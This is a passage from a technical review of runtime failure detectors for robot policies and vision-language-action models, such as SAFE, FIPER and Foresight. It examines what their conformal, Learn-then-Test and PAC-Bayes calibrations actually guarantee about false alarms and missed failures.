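Römer and colleagues compared the two rules under three kinds of threshold. The first is a constant threshold, set from the highest score in each calibration run. The second is the functional conformal band that FAIL-Detect also uses. The third, which they call time-varying, sets a separate limit for each moment. The figures are averages over five tasks and ten nominal levels, from 90% to 99% of successes left unflagged.

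| Rule | Threshold | Proven bound on false alarms | TPR (failures caught) | TNR (successes left unflagged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | α | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Both | Band | α | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Both | Separate limit per moment | None | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Either | Constant | 2α | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| Either | Band | 2α | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Either | Separate limit per moment | None | 1.00 | 0.05 |

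FIPER missed 41% of failures with one of the two thresholds that have the guarantee and 28% with the other. With a separate limit for each moment, it missed only 8% but flagged 35% of successes. Such limits don't control the false alarm rate for a whole run, as the simulated curves in the previous section showed. With a 5% false alarm rate at each of twelve independent moments, 46% of successes would exceed at least one limit. Real scores are not independent from one moment to the next, so the figure for a single score is lower, and requiring both signals for an alarm lowers it further.

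FIPER's main results use the separate limits. Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and window length that scored best across all the test tasks on a measure that rewards early alarms. That choice required labelled failures, even though training and calibration did not. The project page advertises "statistical guarantees on prediction performance", but the proposition doesn't cover the version with the best results.

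If ten shelf picks in a hundred fail, the "both" rule with constant thresholds misses about four failures and interrupts about twelve good picks. Switching to separate limits catches about three more failures but adds about twenty interruptions, or six per extra failure. Switching to "either" with constant thresholds also catches about three more, but adds nearly twelve interruptions for each, so for this mix of picks, loosening the limits reduced misses with fewer added interruptions than changing the rule. Römer and colleagues still suggest "either" for cases where a failure could hurt someone or break expensive equipment.

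None of these detection rates follows from the guarantee, which Römer and colleagues themselves limit to recognising successes.

### More false alarms than the level allows

The ten levels allow 5.5% false alarms on average. The "both" rule flagged 13% of successes with constant thresholds and 16% with the band, more than even the loosest level allows. The "either" rule flagged 57% with constant thresholds, so at least one of the two detectors must have flagged 28% or more of successes.

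Much of the excess probably comes from the test conditions. The proposition covers only successes that resemble the calibration runs, but Römer and colleagues also changed block sizes, target positions and how the rope lay. Judging by their success rates, about two-thirds of the successful test runs in block sorting and block stacking came from altered conditions. The share was about two-fifths in PushT, and all the test runs in the two real-robot tasks used altered conditions. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states the same limit for its own conformal threshold and relies on measurement for other conditions.

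Another likely cause is that FIPER trains the RND network on its calibration runs. The network copies its target unusually well on those runs, so their scores and the resulting threshold are too low. This matters less under the "both" rule, because a valid ACE threshold is enough to preserve the bound. ACE also takes its cell size from the calibration runs, but that reuse is much milder. Under the "either" rule, every false alarm from the faulty RND threshold is also a false alarm for FIPER.

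With the real robots' ten successful calibration runs, the corrected formula in the appendix gives a finite constant threshold at only one of the ten levels. If the experiments had used this formula, neither real-robot task could have had an average detection rate above 10%. Even if every simulated failure had been caught, the average over all five tasks could not have exceeded (3 × 100% + 2 × 10%)/5, or 64%. The reported figure for "either" with constant thresholds is 93%, so the experiments cannot have used the corrected formula.

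The published code appears to use a plain percentile. In *FIPER*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues describe the constant threshold as a percentile of the calibration runs' highest scores, chosen so that, for example, 95% of those runs pass. That pass rate holds for the runs already collected but may not hold for a new one. If the code interpolates between scores, as Sentinel's may have done, all ten levels put the threshold between the two largest of the ten scores. A new success in familiar conditions would then have a 9% to 18% chance of exceeding it, whether the developer asked for a false-alarm rate of 10% or 1%.

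The two real-robot tasks also have a large influence on the averages, because all five tasks count equally even though each real-robot task has twenty test runs and each simulated task has 300 to 800. In the three simulated tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy was within one percentage point of that of ACE alone. Adding the observation score brought clear gains only on the real robots, from 0.82 to 0.85 for folding a rope and from 0.80 to 0.96 for pushing a chair.

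### The same two scores on a surgical robot

The surgical-robot study also tested versions of RND and ACE, adapted to a different type of policy. Unlike FIPER, it used its calibration successes only for calibration and did not deliberately disturb its successful test runs. False alarm rates were low, at 2.5% for RND on the wrist camera and zero for ACE, but RND caught only 42% of failures and ACE 29%.

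The study did not combine the two scores, but its counts for each type of failure bound how many failures a combination could have caught. RND caught 38 of the 40 failures in a task where the robot pulls back tissue, and ACE caught none. When the robot gripped a needle insecurely, ACE caught all 20 failures and RND caught one. Requiring both scores to raise an alarm would have caught at most 50 of the 320 failures (16%), because this rule can catch no more failures of each type than the weaker score does. Accepting an alarm from either score would have caught between 56% and 62%, at a false alarm rate of 2.5%.

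The counts are inconsistent with the premise that failures usually come with both strange observations and scattered plans, although FIPER itself might do better than these adapted scores, and the researchers induced 230 of the 320 failures on purpose. ACE also did poorly with time-varying bands, catching 10% of failures and flagging 17.5% of successes.

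## SAFE and its successors: training on failures, calibrating on successes

Most of the robot scores so far were developed without failed rollouts, so their developers had to guess what a failure looks like. An obvious remedy is to collect some failures and train the score on them. *SAFE* does this for vision-language-action models (VLAs), and several groups have since built on its detector. Such training can lower the miss rate, but it doesn't change what the conformal guarantee covers.

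### How SAFE learns from failures

A VLA may receive a new task every day, so training a separate detector for each task is impractical. SAFE uses one small network for all tasks.

1. Run the VLA on several tasks and label each rollout a success or a failure. Nobody has to mark when a failure began.
2. Each time the VLA plans, copy the numbers in its last layer, just before it turns them into actions, and combine them into one list.
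3. Feed the list to a network with one or two layers, which outputs a score. One version adds up its outputs over the rollout. Another keeps a memory of earlier moments and outputs a single number between 0 and 1.
4. Train the network to give high scores throughout failed rollouts and low scores throughout successful ones.
5. Take other rollouts of the same tasks, keep only the successes, and compute a functional conformal band from them, as FAIL-Detect does.

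SAFE relies on a pattern in a VLA's last-layer activations. When the researchers plotted these activations for the VLA π0-FAST in simulation, failed rollouts of different tasks landed in the same region, which they call the "failure zone". SAFE's failure-detection network adds less than a millisecond to each planning step.

### The guarantee after training on failures

Failures shape the score in step 4, but the threshold in step 5 comes from successes alone. By then the score is a fixed function, and the ranking argument compares a new success with the calibration successes under that function, so it doesn't matter how the developer arrived at it. If someone had swapped the labels during training, the network would give failures the lowest scores and the detector would miss nearly all of them, yet the bound on false alarms would still hold. SAFE also describes the guarantee as a limit on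 the false positive rate.

Training on failures can make a detector much better. In the argument with a million rollouts, the developer saw only successes, and labelled failures rule out many of the splits that argument averaged over. But the developer still has no measurement of the miss rate. Suppose the shelf arm's network trains on 200 failed picks and then flags 196 of them. Because it has adapted to those picks, it might flag only 60% of new ones, and the fifty successes that set the band would look the same whether it flagged 60% or 98%. The developer has to keep some failures out of training to measure the miss rate, and has to calibrate on those failures to bound it.

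SAFE's experiments also used the rollouts in step 5 to choose settings such as the learning rate, keeping the ones that best separated successes from failures. As with FIPER's reuse of its calibration runs, this probably makes the band a little too low.

### What an AUC of 78 says about misses

SAFE mainly reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, shortened here to AUC), given out of 100, where guessing scores 50. The curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successes flagged as the threshold falls.

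SAFE tested three VLAs on ten simulated household tasks, with 50 rollouts per task, and a fourth on eight simulated tasks, with 100 rollouts per task. The tests on a real robot arm used 13 tasks, from closing a drawer to unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. Every test kept some tasks out of training, including three of the 13 on the real robot.

The household simulator stops a rollout when the robot succeeds, so a detector that only measured elapsed time would score perfectly. The researchers therefore compared scores at the length of the shortest rollout for each task. This makes the simulated results more convincing than those of detectors that benefit from failed rollouts being longer.

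The table gives the AUC of the version that adds up its outputs. The last column converts each AUC into a miss rate using the earlier example with normally distributed scores, so the miss rates are only a rough illustration.

| Test | AUC | Equivalent shift | Failures missed at 5% false alarms, if scores were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, training tasks | 81 | 1.3 | 65% |
| Simulation, new tasks | 78 | 1.1 | 71% |
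| Real robot, training tasks | 87 | 1.6 | 53% |
| Real robot, new tasks | 64 | 0.5 | 87% |

An AUC of 78 is good for these tests, in which the best rival reached 74 on new simulated tasks. But a developer uses one threshold, and the AUC hardly restricts the miss rate there. With an AUC of 78 and 5% false alarms, the detection rate can be anywhere from 0 to 82%. The detection rate is zero if the highest-scoring 5% of successes all score higher than every failure.

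The figure of 78 also comes only from simulation. On new tasks with the real robot, SAFE still had the best score, but at 64 it was not far above guessing. The SAFE paper suggests that the real tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common. logpZO and RND, adapted for this comparison to learn from failures as well, scored only 52 and 46. Failure data from ten tasks was evidently not enough to recognise failures in three others.

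SAFE flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on the simulated household tasks after the first time step, before the robot had much chance to make a mistake. One explanation is that some tasks are harder than others. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, ran π0-FAST on the same ten tasks and found that it put two moka pots on a stove in 1 of 50 attempts but put two groceries in a basket in all 50. A detector could catch many failures in such a test by recognising the hard task, but this would not help it tell failures from successes on a task that the robot completes half the time.

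### Calibrating on familiar tasks, working on new ones

The bound on false alarms also fails here, because the band comes from successes on the training tasks and the VLA then works on other tasks. A success on a new task is not exchangeable with the calibration successes, so the ranking argument doesn't apply. In the normal example with a threshold of 1.645, if successes on a new task score one standard deviation higher on average, the detector flags 26% of them instead of 5%. Such a shift is likely, because training lowered the scores of successes on the training tasks but did not directly lower them on other tasks.

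SAFE checked this in five test settings. The share of successes left unflagged stayed close to the target in two and fell below it in three. None of the rival scores met the target in all five.

In principle, a developer could get a false-alarm guarantee for new tasks by treating each task as one draw. Suppose the developer picks tasks at random, trains the network on some, and sets ten others aside with one success from each. A success on another randomly picked task is then exchangeable with those ten, and a threshold at the largest of their scores allows at most 9.1% false alarms, averaged over tasks. More rollouts of the same ten tasks wouldn't lower that limit, because it depends on the number of tasks. SAFE's real-robot test had only ten training tasks, so holding any back for calibration would have left fewer to learn from.

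### SAFECAST: adding disturbed scenes

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to make the data more like deployment. They reran the VLA after adding objects to the scene, cluttering the background or rewording the instruction, then added the new rollouts to SAFE's training data, its calibration data, or both. They still set the threshold using successful calibration runs.

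They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged rollouts that really failed) with recall (another name for the TPR):

F1 = 2 × caught failures / (2 × caught failures + false alarms + missed failures).

SAFE's average F1 was 0.41 and SAFECAST's was 0.54 for the VLA π0 on a real robot under stronger changes, such as new objects and new tasks. Predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73.

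That comparison depends heavily on how many rollouts failed. Always predicting failure gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of rollouts that fail, p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). A score of 0.73 means about 58% of the rollouts failed. The next table shows what happens to a detector that catches 30% of failures and flags 5% of successes when only the share of failures changes.

| Share of rollouts that fail | F1 of this detector | F1 of always predicting failure |
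|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 26% | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The detector has the same miss rate and false alarm rate in every row. In the top row, its F1 score is much lower than that of a detector that stops every run, and in the bottom row it is much higher. F1 doesn't count successful runs that a detector correctly leaves alone, so when most runs fail, a detector that stops every run scores well, even though no warehouse would want it.

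SAFE's 0.41 is still a bad result because it reflects many missed failures. At the 5% level, its F1 was 0.153. With 58% of rollouts failing, that means it caught 8% of failures if it raised no false alarms, and 14% if it flagged every success. The same calculation gives a range for each version that Rajaprakash and colleagues tested. These ranges are approximate because the F1 scores are averages over 30 repetitions.

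| Disturbed runs added to | Average F1, levels 10% to 90% | F1 at the 5% level | Failures caught at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SAFE) | 0.41 | 0.15 | 8–14% |
| Calibration only | 0.45 | 0.13 | 7–12% |
| Training only | 0.58 | 0.41 | 26–45% |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.54 | 0.24 | 14–24% |

Adding disturbed runs to the training data helped considerably. Adding them to the calibration data as well, with the training data unchanged, reduced the number of failures caught, probably because successes in disturbed scenes score higher and so raise the threshold. The higher threshold protects successful runs in cluttered scenes from interruption, as calibration on successes should, but it also misses more failures.

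Results for π0-FAST on the real robot were better. SAFE averaged 0.75 and SAFECAST 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure. SAFECAST also reports an AUC of 0.26 for SAFE with π0. That figure apparently covers only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds reached, so it isn't comparable with the 64 and 78 above, and a value below 0.5 doesn't mean SAFE did worse than guessing.

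Rajaprakash and colleagues write that their method does not restore the formal guarantee. A calibration set that mixes ordinary and disturbed scenes matches deployment only if the robot meets the same mix. Adding more variety to the set didn't reliably help. When they added changes of lighting, table texture and grammar, the detector generally did worse than with extra objects and paraphrases alone.

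### FailureSpot: marking the moment of failure

SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed rollout as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, therefore marked when each failure began, but used these marks for only 15% of the rollouts of three training tasks, choosing those about which the network was least certain. Before that, they trained the network without labels to recognise odd movements, such as successive plans that disagree or an arm that hardly moves.

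The labels matter a lot in this first stage. On seven new tasks, the network trained on odd movements alone had an AUC of 30 for π0, much worse than guessing. π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, so its plans stay consistent. For π0-FAST, which tends to fail by swinging the arm about, the AUC was 74. Training on the marked rollouts raised the AUC to 82 for π0 and 83 for π0-FAST. Without failures, the developer could not have known that the score tended to be lower for failures than for successes with π0, but higher with π0-FAST. For a third VLA, OpenVLA, the AUC rose only from 38 to 50, so the labels weren't always enough.

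Ma and colleagues still set the threshold on successes from the training tasks and give no bound on misses. Some successful rollouts include a temporary failure, such as a missed grasp followed by a second attempt, and the network learns from their labels to score that stretch highly. If such rollouts are among the calibration successes, their high scores count as normal and raise the threshold. The detector may then miss a robot that fumbles in the same way and never recovers.

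### Foresight: one detector for several policies

SAFE needs access to the VLA's internals, whereas Foresight uses a world model's predictions. A small network, trained on rollouts labelled as successes or failures, turns these predictions into a score. The same detector can in principle monitor different policies.

The threshold again comes from successful runs, and Zhang and colleagues guarantee only a limit on false alarms, assuming exchangeability. They did use failures to choose the level α, picking whichever of 15 values gave the best balanced accuracy. Choosing the best measured result helps balance the two kinds of error but doesn't prove a bound on either. The balanced accuracies on three simulated benchmarks were 0.94, 0.80 and 0.78, so the false alarm and miss rates added up to 12%, 40% and 44%.

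The researchers chose a 2% level on the first two benchmarks. That level needs at least 49 calibration successes, but the published data splits imply only about 25 and 10. They also computed the average curve and the width of the band from the same successes they then ranked, without splitting the data. So the formula's 2% setting is not a proven false alarm rate.

The comparison on real robots also shows that training on failures doesn't always improve detection. In three of four settings, at least one of RND and FAIL-Detect, both fitted only to successes, had a higher AUC than both versions of SAFE. Foresight beat the success-only scores in three of the four. The test sets were small, with 44 to 120 rollouts per policy, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

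A failure detector trained on one policy can also perform poorly on another. Foresight had an AUC of 0.94 when trained on rollouts of the VLA π0.5 and tested on ACT, a simpler policy, but only 0.56 when trained on ACT and tested on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that ACT tends to fail after missing a toy, while π0.5 may pick up the next toy and come back for the one it missed. A detector trained only on ACT could classify that recovery as a failure.

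### VLA-FAIL: no failure data

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) went back to using no failed runs. It combines two scores, one for how far the VLA's last-layer activations lie from those on its training data and one for how much successive plans disagree. It raises an alarm when either score exceeds its own conformal threshold, so its bound on the false-alarm rate is 2α.

Seligmann and colleagues are the most explicit about misses, writing that the detector can miss failures in which both the internal numbers and the actions stay consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. They add that the detector offers no formal safety guarantees and that a robot working around people can't rely on it alone.

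| Detector | Training data for the score | Threshold set on | What the researchers promise about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | Successes on training tasks | No bound; more failures caught than by rivals in tests |
| SAFECAST | The same, plus disturbed scenes | Successes, some in disturbed scenes | No bound; better F1 than SAFE in tests |
| FailureSpot | Odd movements, then marked failures | Successes on training tasks | No bound; better AUC for two of three VLAs |
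| Foresight | Successes and failures | Successes | No bound; α chosen with the help of failures |
| VLA-FAIL | The VLA's own training data | Calibration runs without failures | No guarantee; names the failures it can miss |

Some of these researchers had failures they could have calibrated on. For π0 on the real robot, SAFECAST's calibration data contained 23 successes and 49 failures, but according to the method's description, only the successes set the threshold. Rajaprakash and colleagues also mention balancing successes and failures in the calibration samples, so the failures may have entered the calculation. If they did, their higher scores would have raised the threshold and caused more misses. Ranking the 49 failures separately would have bounded the miss rate for failures of the same kind.

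## Warning systems that do bound missed failures, and what they need

Some papers prove a bound on missed failures that holds for any distribution of the data. This is consistent with the argument with N rollouts, which concerned a developer who has seen only successes, because the systems below also use records of failures.

### Ranking failures instead of successes

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, keep the conformal method but calibrate on unsafe examples. They prove that the probability of no warning in an unsafe situation is at most ε + 1/(M + 1), where M is the number of unsafe examples and ε is a setting the developer chooses. They assume only that the new situation is exchangeable with the calibration examples.

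For the shelf arm, a developer would record the highest score that each of fifty failed picks reached before failing. The threshold for a 5% limit on missed failures is the second lowest of these scores, and the detector raises an alarm when a pick reaches it. This is the earlier recipe with successes and failures swapped, so the detector misses a new failed pick with probability 2/51, or 3.9%. The calculation doesn't use successful picks, so it doesn't limit how many of them the detector flags.

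Luo and colleagues tested this on simulated grasps. The score was a network's estimate of whether the grasp would hold. With ε at 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and flagged 11% of good ones. When they replaced the score with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system flagged 90% to 95% of good grasps. With the same random numbers, a threshold set on successes alone would flag 5% of good grasps and miss 95% of failures.

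They also proved that, with M unsafe examples, any rule that uses only the ranking of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most ε must have a false alarm rate of at least 1 − (M + 1)ε. At ε = 5% and with no unsafe examples, this minimum is 95%, about the same as in the argument with a million rollouts. It falls to 50% with nine unsafe examples and to zero with nineteen, although a poor score will still produce a false alarm rate far above the minimum.

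Failure examples can be easy to collect. In a second test, on recorded traffic from Boston and Singapore, "unsafe" meant that another car came closer than a set distance, so ordinary driving supplied 50 to 70 examples without a crash. The miss rate stayed within one or two percentage points of the chosen level, and the false alarm rate was well below 1%. For a robot arm that drops jars, there is no similarly convenient substitute unless a near-drop counts as a failure.

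The guarantee covers each failure separately, so misses may still come in clusters. If failures are equally common every day, a 5% miss rate could mean that the system catches every failure on nineteen days and none on the twentieth. Luo and colleagues think this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision. Clustering might matter a great deal to the owner of a large fleet.

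How often failures happen doesn't affect the bound, because the bound uses only unsafe examples, but the mix of failures matters, as it did for STAC. If a new supplier's jars lead to more wrong labels, which the arm's detector often misses, the calibration failures are no longer exchangeable with the new ones, and the miss rate can exceed the bound.

### PAC-Bayes bounds from labelled rollouts

In 2022, Farid and colleagues ran a drone's obstacle-avoidance policy in thousands of simulated environments, labelled each rollout a success or a crash, and trained a neural network to predict the crashes from camera images. A network can fit its training rollouts too closely and do worse on new ones, so they used a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") to put an upper limit on the difference.

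The developer first chooses a probability distribution over possible detectors, called the prior, without looking at the N rollouts that will go into the bound. Training on those rollouts turns it into a second distribution, the posterior, from which the developer draws the detector to use. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of rollouts,

true error ≤ training error + √((KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N).

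KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the posterior from the prior. With N = 10,000 and δ = 1%, the margin is 2.2 percentage points when KL is 0 and 5.5 points when KL is 50, so a detector that changes more in training gets a weaker bound. Each rollout counts as one data point, as in conformal calibration.

The error in this first bound is the share of all rollouts that the detector gets wrong, counting both misses and false alarms. It can be small even if the detector misses most failures. The last column below divides the proven limit on this error by the share of rollouts that fail, which gives the limit on the miss rate if every error were a miss.

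| Simulated test | Rollouts that fail | Proven limit on all errors | Failures that could go unflagged within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, obstacles placed at random | 25.3% | 12.8% | 51% |
| Drone, obstacles hidden behind others | 51.4% | 15.4% | 30% |
| Grasping mugs, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 70% |
| Grasping mugs, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 58% |
| Grasping mugs, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 29% |

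Farid and colleagues illustrate the problem themselves with a small example. A robot sees a number o, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, and fails if o plus a second, unseen number drawn the same way is at least 1. This happens in 12.5% of runs. Even at the worst observation, o = 1, the chance of failure is only 50%, so raising an alarm never reduces the expected number of errors. A detector trained to minimize errors will therefore never raise an alarm. Its error rate is 12.5% and its miss rate is 100%, and more data would not help.

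They therefore prove a second bound, in which the developer weights the two kinds of error separately. Putting all the weight on misses bounds the miss rate. This bound needs enough labelled failures to be useful, because its margin is divided by a cautious estimate of the share of rollouts that fail. The 2.2-point margin above would become about 9 points if a quarter of rollouts failed. If one in a hundred failed, it would exceed 200 points, and the bound would no longer limit the miss rate.

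On the real drone, the detector caught all 11 crashes in 30 flights and raised 3 false alarms in the other 19. To find out whether an alarm was right, the researchers flew the same course again with the detector switched off. With real mugs and the middle policy, the detector was wrong in 4 of 30 trials, or 13.3%, slightly above the proven bound of 13.0%. Thirty trials are too few to tell whether the true error rate exceeds the bound, and a bound computed from simulated rollouts doesn't strictly cover real ones.

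### Missed failures per failure and per rollout

Papers use "missed failures" for two different quantities. One is the miss rate used so far, the share of failures that go unflagged. The other is the share of all rollouts that fail and go unflagged. If π is the share of rollouts that fail, then

share of all rollouts that fail unflagged = π × miss rate.

| Picks that fail | Failures that go unflagged | All picks that fail unflagged |
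|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.95% |

Every row satisfies a 5% bound on the last column, including the third, where the detector catches no failures. In the fourth row, the detector does no better than raising alarms at random on 5% of picks, but fewer than 1% of picks fail unflagged.

A warehouse manager who wants to know how many jars will break without warning per thousand picks needs the per-rollout figure. But a good policy can make this figure small without any help from the detector, and it rises when the policy gets worse. If the detector in the last row kept its 95% miss rate while the failure share rose from 1% to 40%, 38% of picks would fail unflagged. A developer who calibrates only on successes can still bound the per-rollout figure, given a count of how often the robot fails.

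### Warnings with a set lead time

A warning is of little use if it comes too late to prevent the failure. In *Conformal Preemption of Failures in Sequential Decision-Making Agents*, Katz, Braimah and colleagues (2026) built a conformal wrapper, a program around an existing policy that issues warnings a chosen time before a failure. They prove that, for any policy, the rate of "unpreempted" failures stays below any level the user picks if the calibration and test episodes are exchangeable.

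They also designed a training objective to keep false alarms down. In small problems where the lowest possible false alarm rate can be computed, the wrapper came close to that rate. They tested the wrapper on a simulated walking humanoid and a simulated quadcopter too. When they broke exchangeability on purpose, the rate of unpreempted failures rose fairly gradually.

"Unpreempted failure rate" could mean either of the two quantities, and the choice matters. Suppose the shelf arm's developer has 100 labelled picks, ten of them failures, and wants to limit this rate to 5%.

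- To bound the share of all picks that fail without warning, the developer ranks all 100 and gives each success an infinite score, since a success can't be a missed failure. The threshold can then be the fifth-lowest score, because 5/101 is just under 5%. Four of the ten known failures lie below it. If one pick in ten fails, the detector may miss about half of all failures and still meet the limit.
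- To bound the share of failures that go unflagged, the developer ranks only the ten failures. Ten are too few for a 5% limit, so the detector has to flag every pick.

If only four of the 100 picks had failed, the first method would have set an infinite threshold, and the detector would never have raised an alarm.

Both methods require information about which picks failed. The same must be true of the wrapper under either reading, because successful episodes alone can't give a bound that holds for every policy unless the wrapper warns almost constantly.

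### Learn-then-Test and two targets at once

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison with one-class calibration. Its detector, VLA-TUG, is a small network that takes a VLA's internal activations as input, much as SAFE does. It trains only on the part of each failed rollout before the failure begins. A Gemini model labeled that moment from the videos, so the guarantee applies to failures with the start times Gemini assigned.

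Learn-then-Test sets the detector's threshold by treating each candidate value as a hypothesis to check against labelled rollouts. The developer chooses two targets, such as flagging at most 20% of successes and catching at least 35% of failures by the time they begin.

1. For each of 181 thresholds, count how many calibration successes the detector would flag and how many calibration failures it would catch in time.
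2. Calculate how likely counts this good would be if the threshold missed one of the targets.
3. Accept the threshold only if this probability is very small for both targets.
4. Use the accepted threshold that catches the most calibration failures in time. If there is none, report that the targets can't be certified.

Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues allow a 10% chance that any accepted threshold violates a target and divide it among 40 sequences of tests, so each test must be significant at the 0.25% level. With 80 successes and 100 failures, about the size of their calibration sets, a threshold would pass the tests for the two targets above only if it flagged at most 6 of the successes and caught at least 50 of the failures in time.

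They compared this with two conformal thresholds on the same detector, one constant and one a time-varying band like SAFE's. Both were set from successful runs alone. The table gives the results on a simulated benchmark at a 20% false alarm target. The conformal results are averaged over 14 runs, and the Learn-then-Test results over the 7 runs with a certified threshold.

| | Learn-then-Test | Constant conformal threshold | Conformal band |
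|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data that set the threshold | Successes and failures | Successes | Successes |
| Guaranteed share of failures caught in time | 35% | None | None |
| Familiar tasks: successes flagged | 10.4% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | 58.1% | 72.9% | 54.4% |
| New tasks: successes flagged | 15.5% | 37.2% | 30.7% |
| New tasks: failures caught in time | 37.0% | 61.8% | 47.0% |

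The constant conformal threshold caught more failures than Learn-then-Test because it flagged more runs overall, including more successes. Learn-then-Test used labelled failures to guarantee a minimum share of failures caught in time, but that minimum was only 35%. Loosening the false alarm target to 50% raised it to 65%. At a 10% target, Learn-then-Test certified nothing in any run.

It seems a little unfair of Podolinsky and colleagues to criticize the constant threshold for meeting the false-alarm target in only 57% to 71% of runs on familiar tasks. Conformal calibration bounds the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets, and at all seven levels they tested, that average was below the target or within 0.1 percentage points of it. Learn-then-Test gives a stronger kind of guarantee, since at least 90% of calibration sets yield either thresholds that meet both targets or no threshold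 at all.

A bound on misses also makes it possible to bound the probability that an alarm is real. If a share π of rollouts fail, the detector catches at least a share β of failures and flags at most a share α of successes, then

probability that a flagged rollout fails ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

With the 20% and 35% targets, this lower bound was 71% on the benchmark, where about 58% of rollouts failed. For a shelf arm that fails in 5% of picks, the same targets guarantee only 8%. A developer who calibrates only on successes has to set β to zero, which makes the bound zero at any failure rate π.

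The guarantees cover new rollouts of familiar tasks. On new tasks, five of the seven certified runs met the false alarm target and four met the detection target. Most of the real robot arm's 399 rollouts were failures, and each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successes, too few for Learn-then-Test to certify a useful pair of targets.

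## What a developer can claim after calibrating on 50 successes

Suppose the shelf arm's developer watched 55 attempts, discarded the five that failed, and used the 50 successful picks to set the threshold at the 5% level. The threshold is then the second-highest of the 50 scores, which was 7.4 in the earlier example. The table lists six claims the developer might make to the warehouse.

| Claim | Verdict | Wording that the data support |
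|---|---|---|
| "It interrupts at most 5% of successful picks." | Supported, with two conditions | Under the conditions of the 50 picks, a new successful pick sets off an alarm with probability at most 5%, averaged over calibration sets. |
| "This particular detector's false alarm rate is below 5%." | Probably true, but not proven | With 95% confidence, this detector flags at most 9.1% of such successes. |
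| "It catches 95% of failures." | Unsupported | Nobody has measured how many failures it catches. |
| "An alarm means failure with 95% confidence." | Unsupported | At most 5% of successful picks, on average, would set off an alarm. |
| "No alarm means the run is safe." | Unsupported | The score stayed at or below the second-highest score of 50 successful picks. |
| "At most 18% of picks fail without an alarm." | Supported, but not because of the detector | With 95% confidence, at most 18% of picks fail, flagged or not. |

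A device that ignores the arm and raises an alarm on a random 5% of picks would meet the same limit on false alarms as the detector. If a claim would be untrue of this device, it can't follow from the calibration.

### Claims about successful picks

The first claim follows from the ranking argument, which gives a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%, that the arm interrupts any given good pick. An arm that makes 1,000 picks a day and succeeds in 909 of them would interrupt about 36 good picks a day on average, which may be more than a manager expects on hearing "5%".

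The second claim concerns the specific threshold the developer has. As calculated earlier, about 28% of detectors calibrated this way have a false-alarm rate above 5%. By the same calculation, only 5% have a rate above 9.1%. The fact that 49 of the 50 calibration picks stayed at or below the threshold doesn't support the claim, because the recipe sets the threshold so that 49 pass whatever the scores are, barring ties.

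### Claims about failures and alarms

Calibrating on 50 successes does not support the claim "catches 95% of failures." The 95% is the share of successes that the threshold is meant to leave unflagged. A device that flags 5% of runs at random also leaves 95% of successes unflagged, but it catches only 5% of failures.

Calibration limits the probability of an alarm given a success, but the claim about an alarm concerns the probability of a failure given an alarm. Picks flagged by the random device fail about 9% of the time, like any other picks. When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector catches every failure.

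The claim "no alarm means the run is safe" has two faults. First, picks that the random device does not flag also fail about 9% of the time, and a real detector can do slightly worse. If failures score lower than successes, so that the detector flags 5% of successes and no failures, then 9.5% of the silent picks fail. Second, the labels record whether the jar reached the bin in time, not whether the run was safe. If the arm brushed a worker's hand during one of the fifty picks and still delivered the jar, that contact is part of what the detector treats as normal.

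An operator can conclude even less from silence partway through a run. When Agia and colleagues tested STAC on boxes of unfamiliar sizes, its alarms in failed runs came an average of 14.7 seconds into the 24 seconds allowed. Halfway through a typical failing run, an operator relying on the detector would still have had no warning.

### How published papers phrase it

*SAFE* correctly states the guarantee as a limit on alarms during a new successful rollout. Its next sentence begins with "conversely" and adds that when a score leaves the band, "we can declare a failure with nominal confidence" 1 − α. A statistician might read this charitably as rejecting the hypothesis of success at level α. Most readers will probably take it to mean that the rollout has failed with 95% probability, which doesn't follow from the guarantee. If the random device flagged 1% of picks instead of 5%, its alarms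 would have a nominal confidence of 99%, but still only 9% of the flagged picks would be failures.

An alarm is evidence that a rollout differs from the calibration successes, but it doesn't establish that the rollout failed, because a success on a new task may also differ from them.

Agia and colleagues write that their calibration keeps false alarms low, "such that any warnings are likely failures", and that conformal prediction formalizes this intuition. Their proposition formalizes only the part about false alarms. In an appendix, they write more carefully that warnings likely correspond to an out-of-distribution scenario. This avoids equating unfamiliar scenarios with failures, but it still reverses the conditional probability.

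The paper's results show that the phrase is much truer in some conditions than in others. In Cover Object under familiar conditions, the rounded percentages are consistent with 43 successes, one failure and four warnings, three of them false. In Close Box, about 60% of STAC's warnings were real under familiar conditions. The warnings were most reliable with unfamiliar box sizes, which the guarantee doesn't cover. There the policy failed 59% of the time, and about 95% of the warnings were real.

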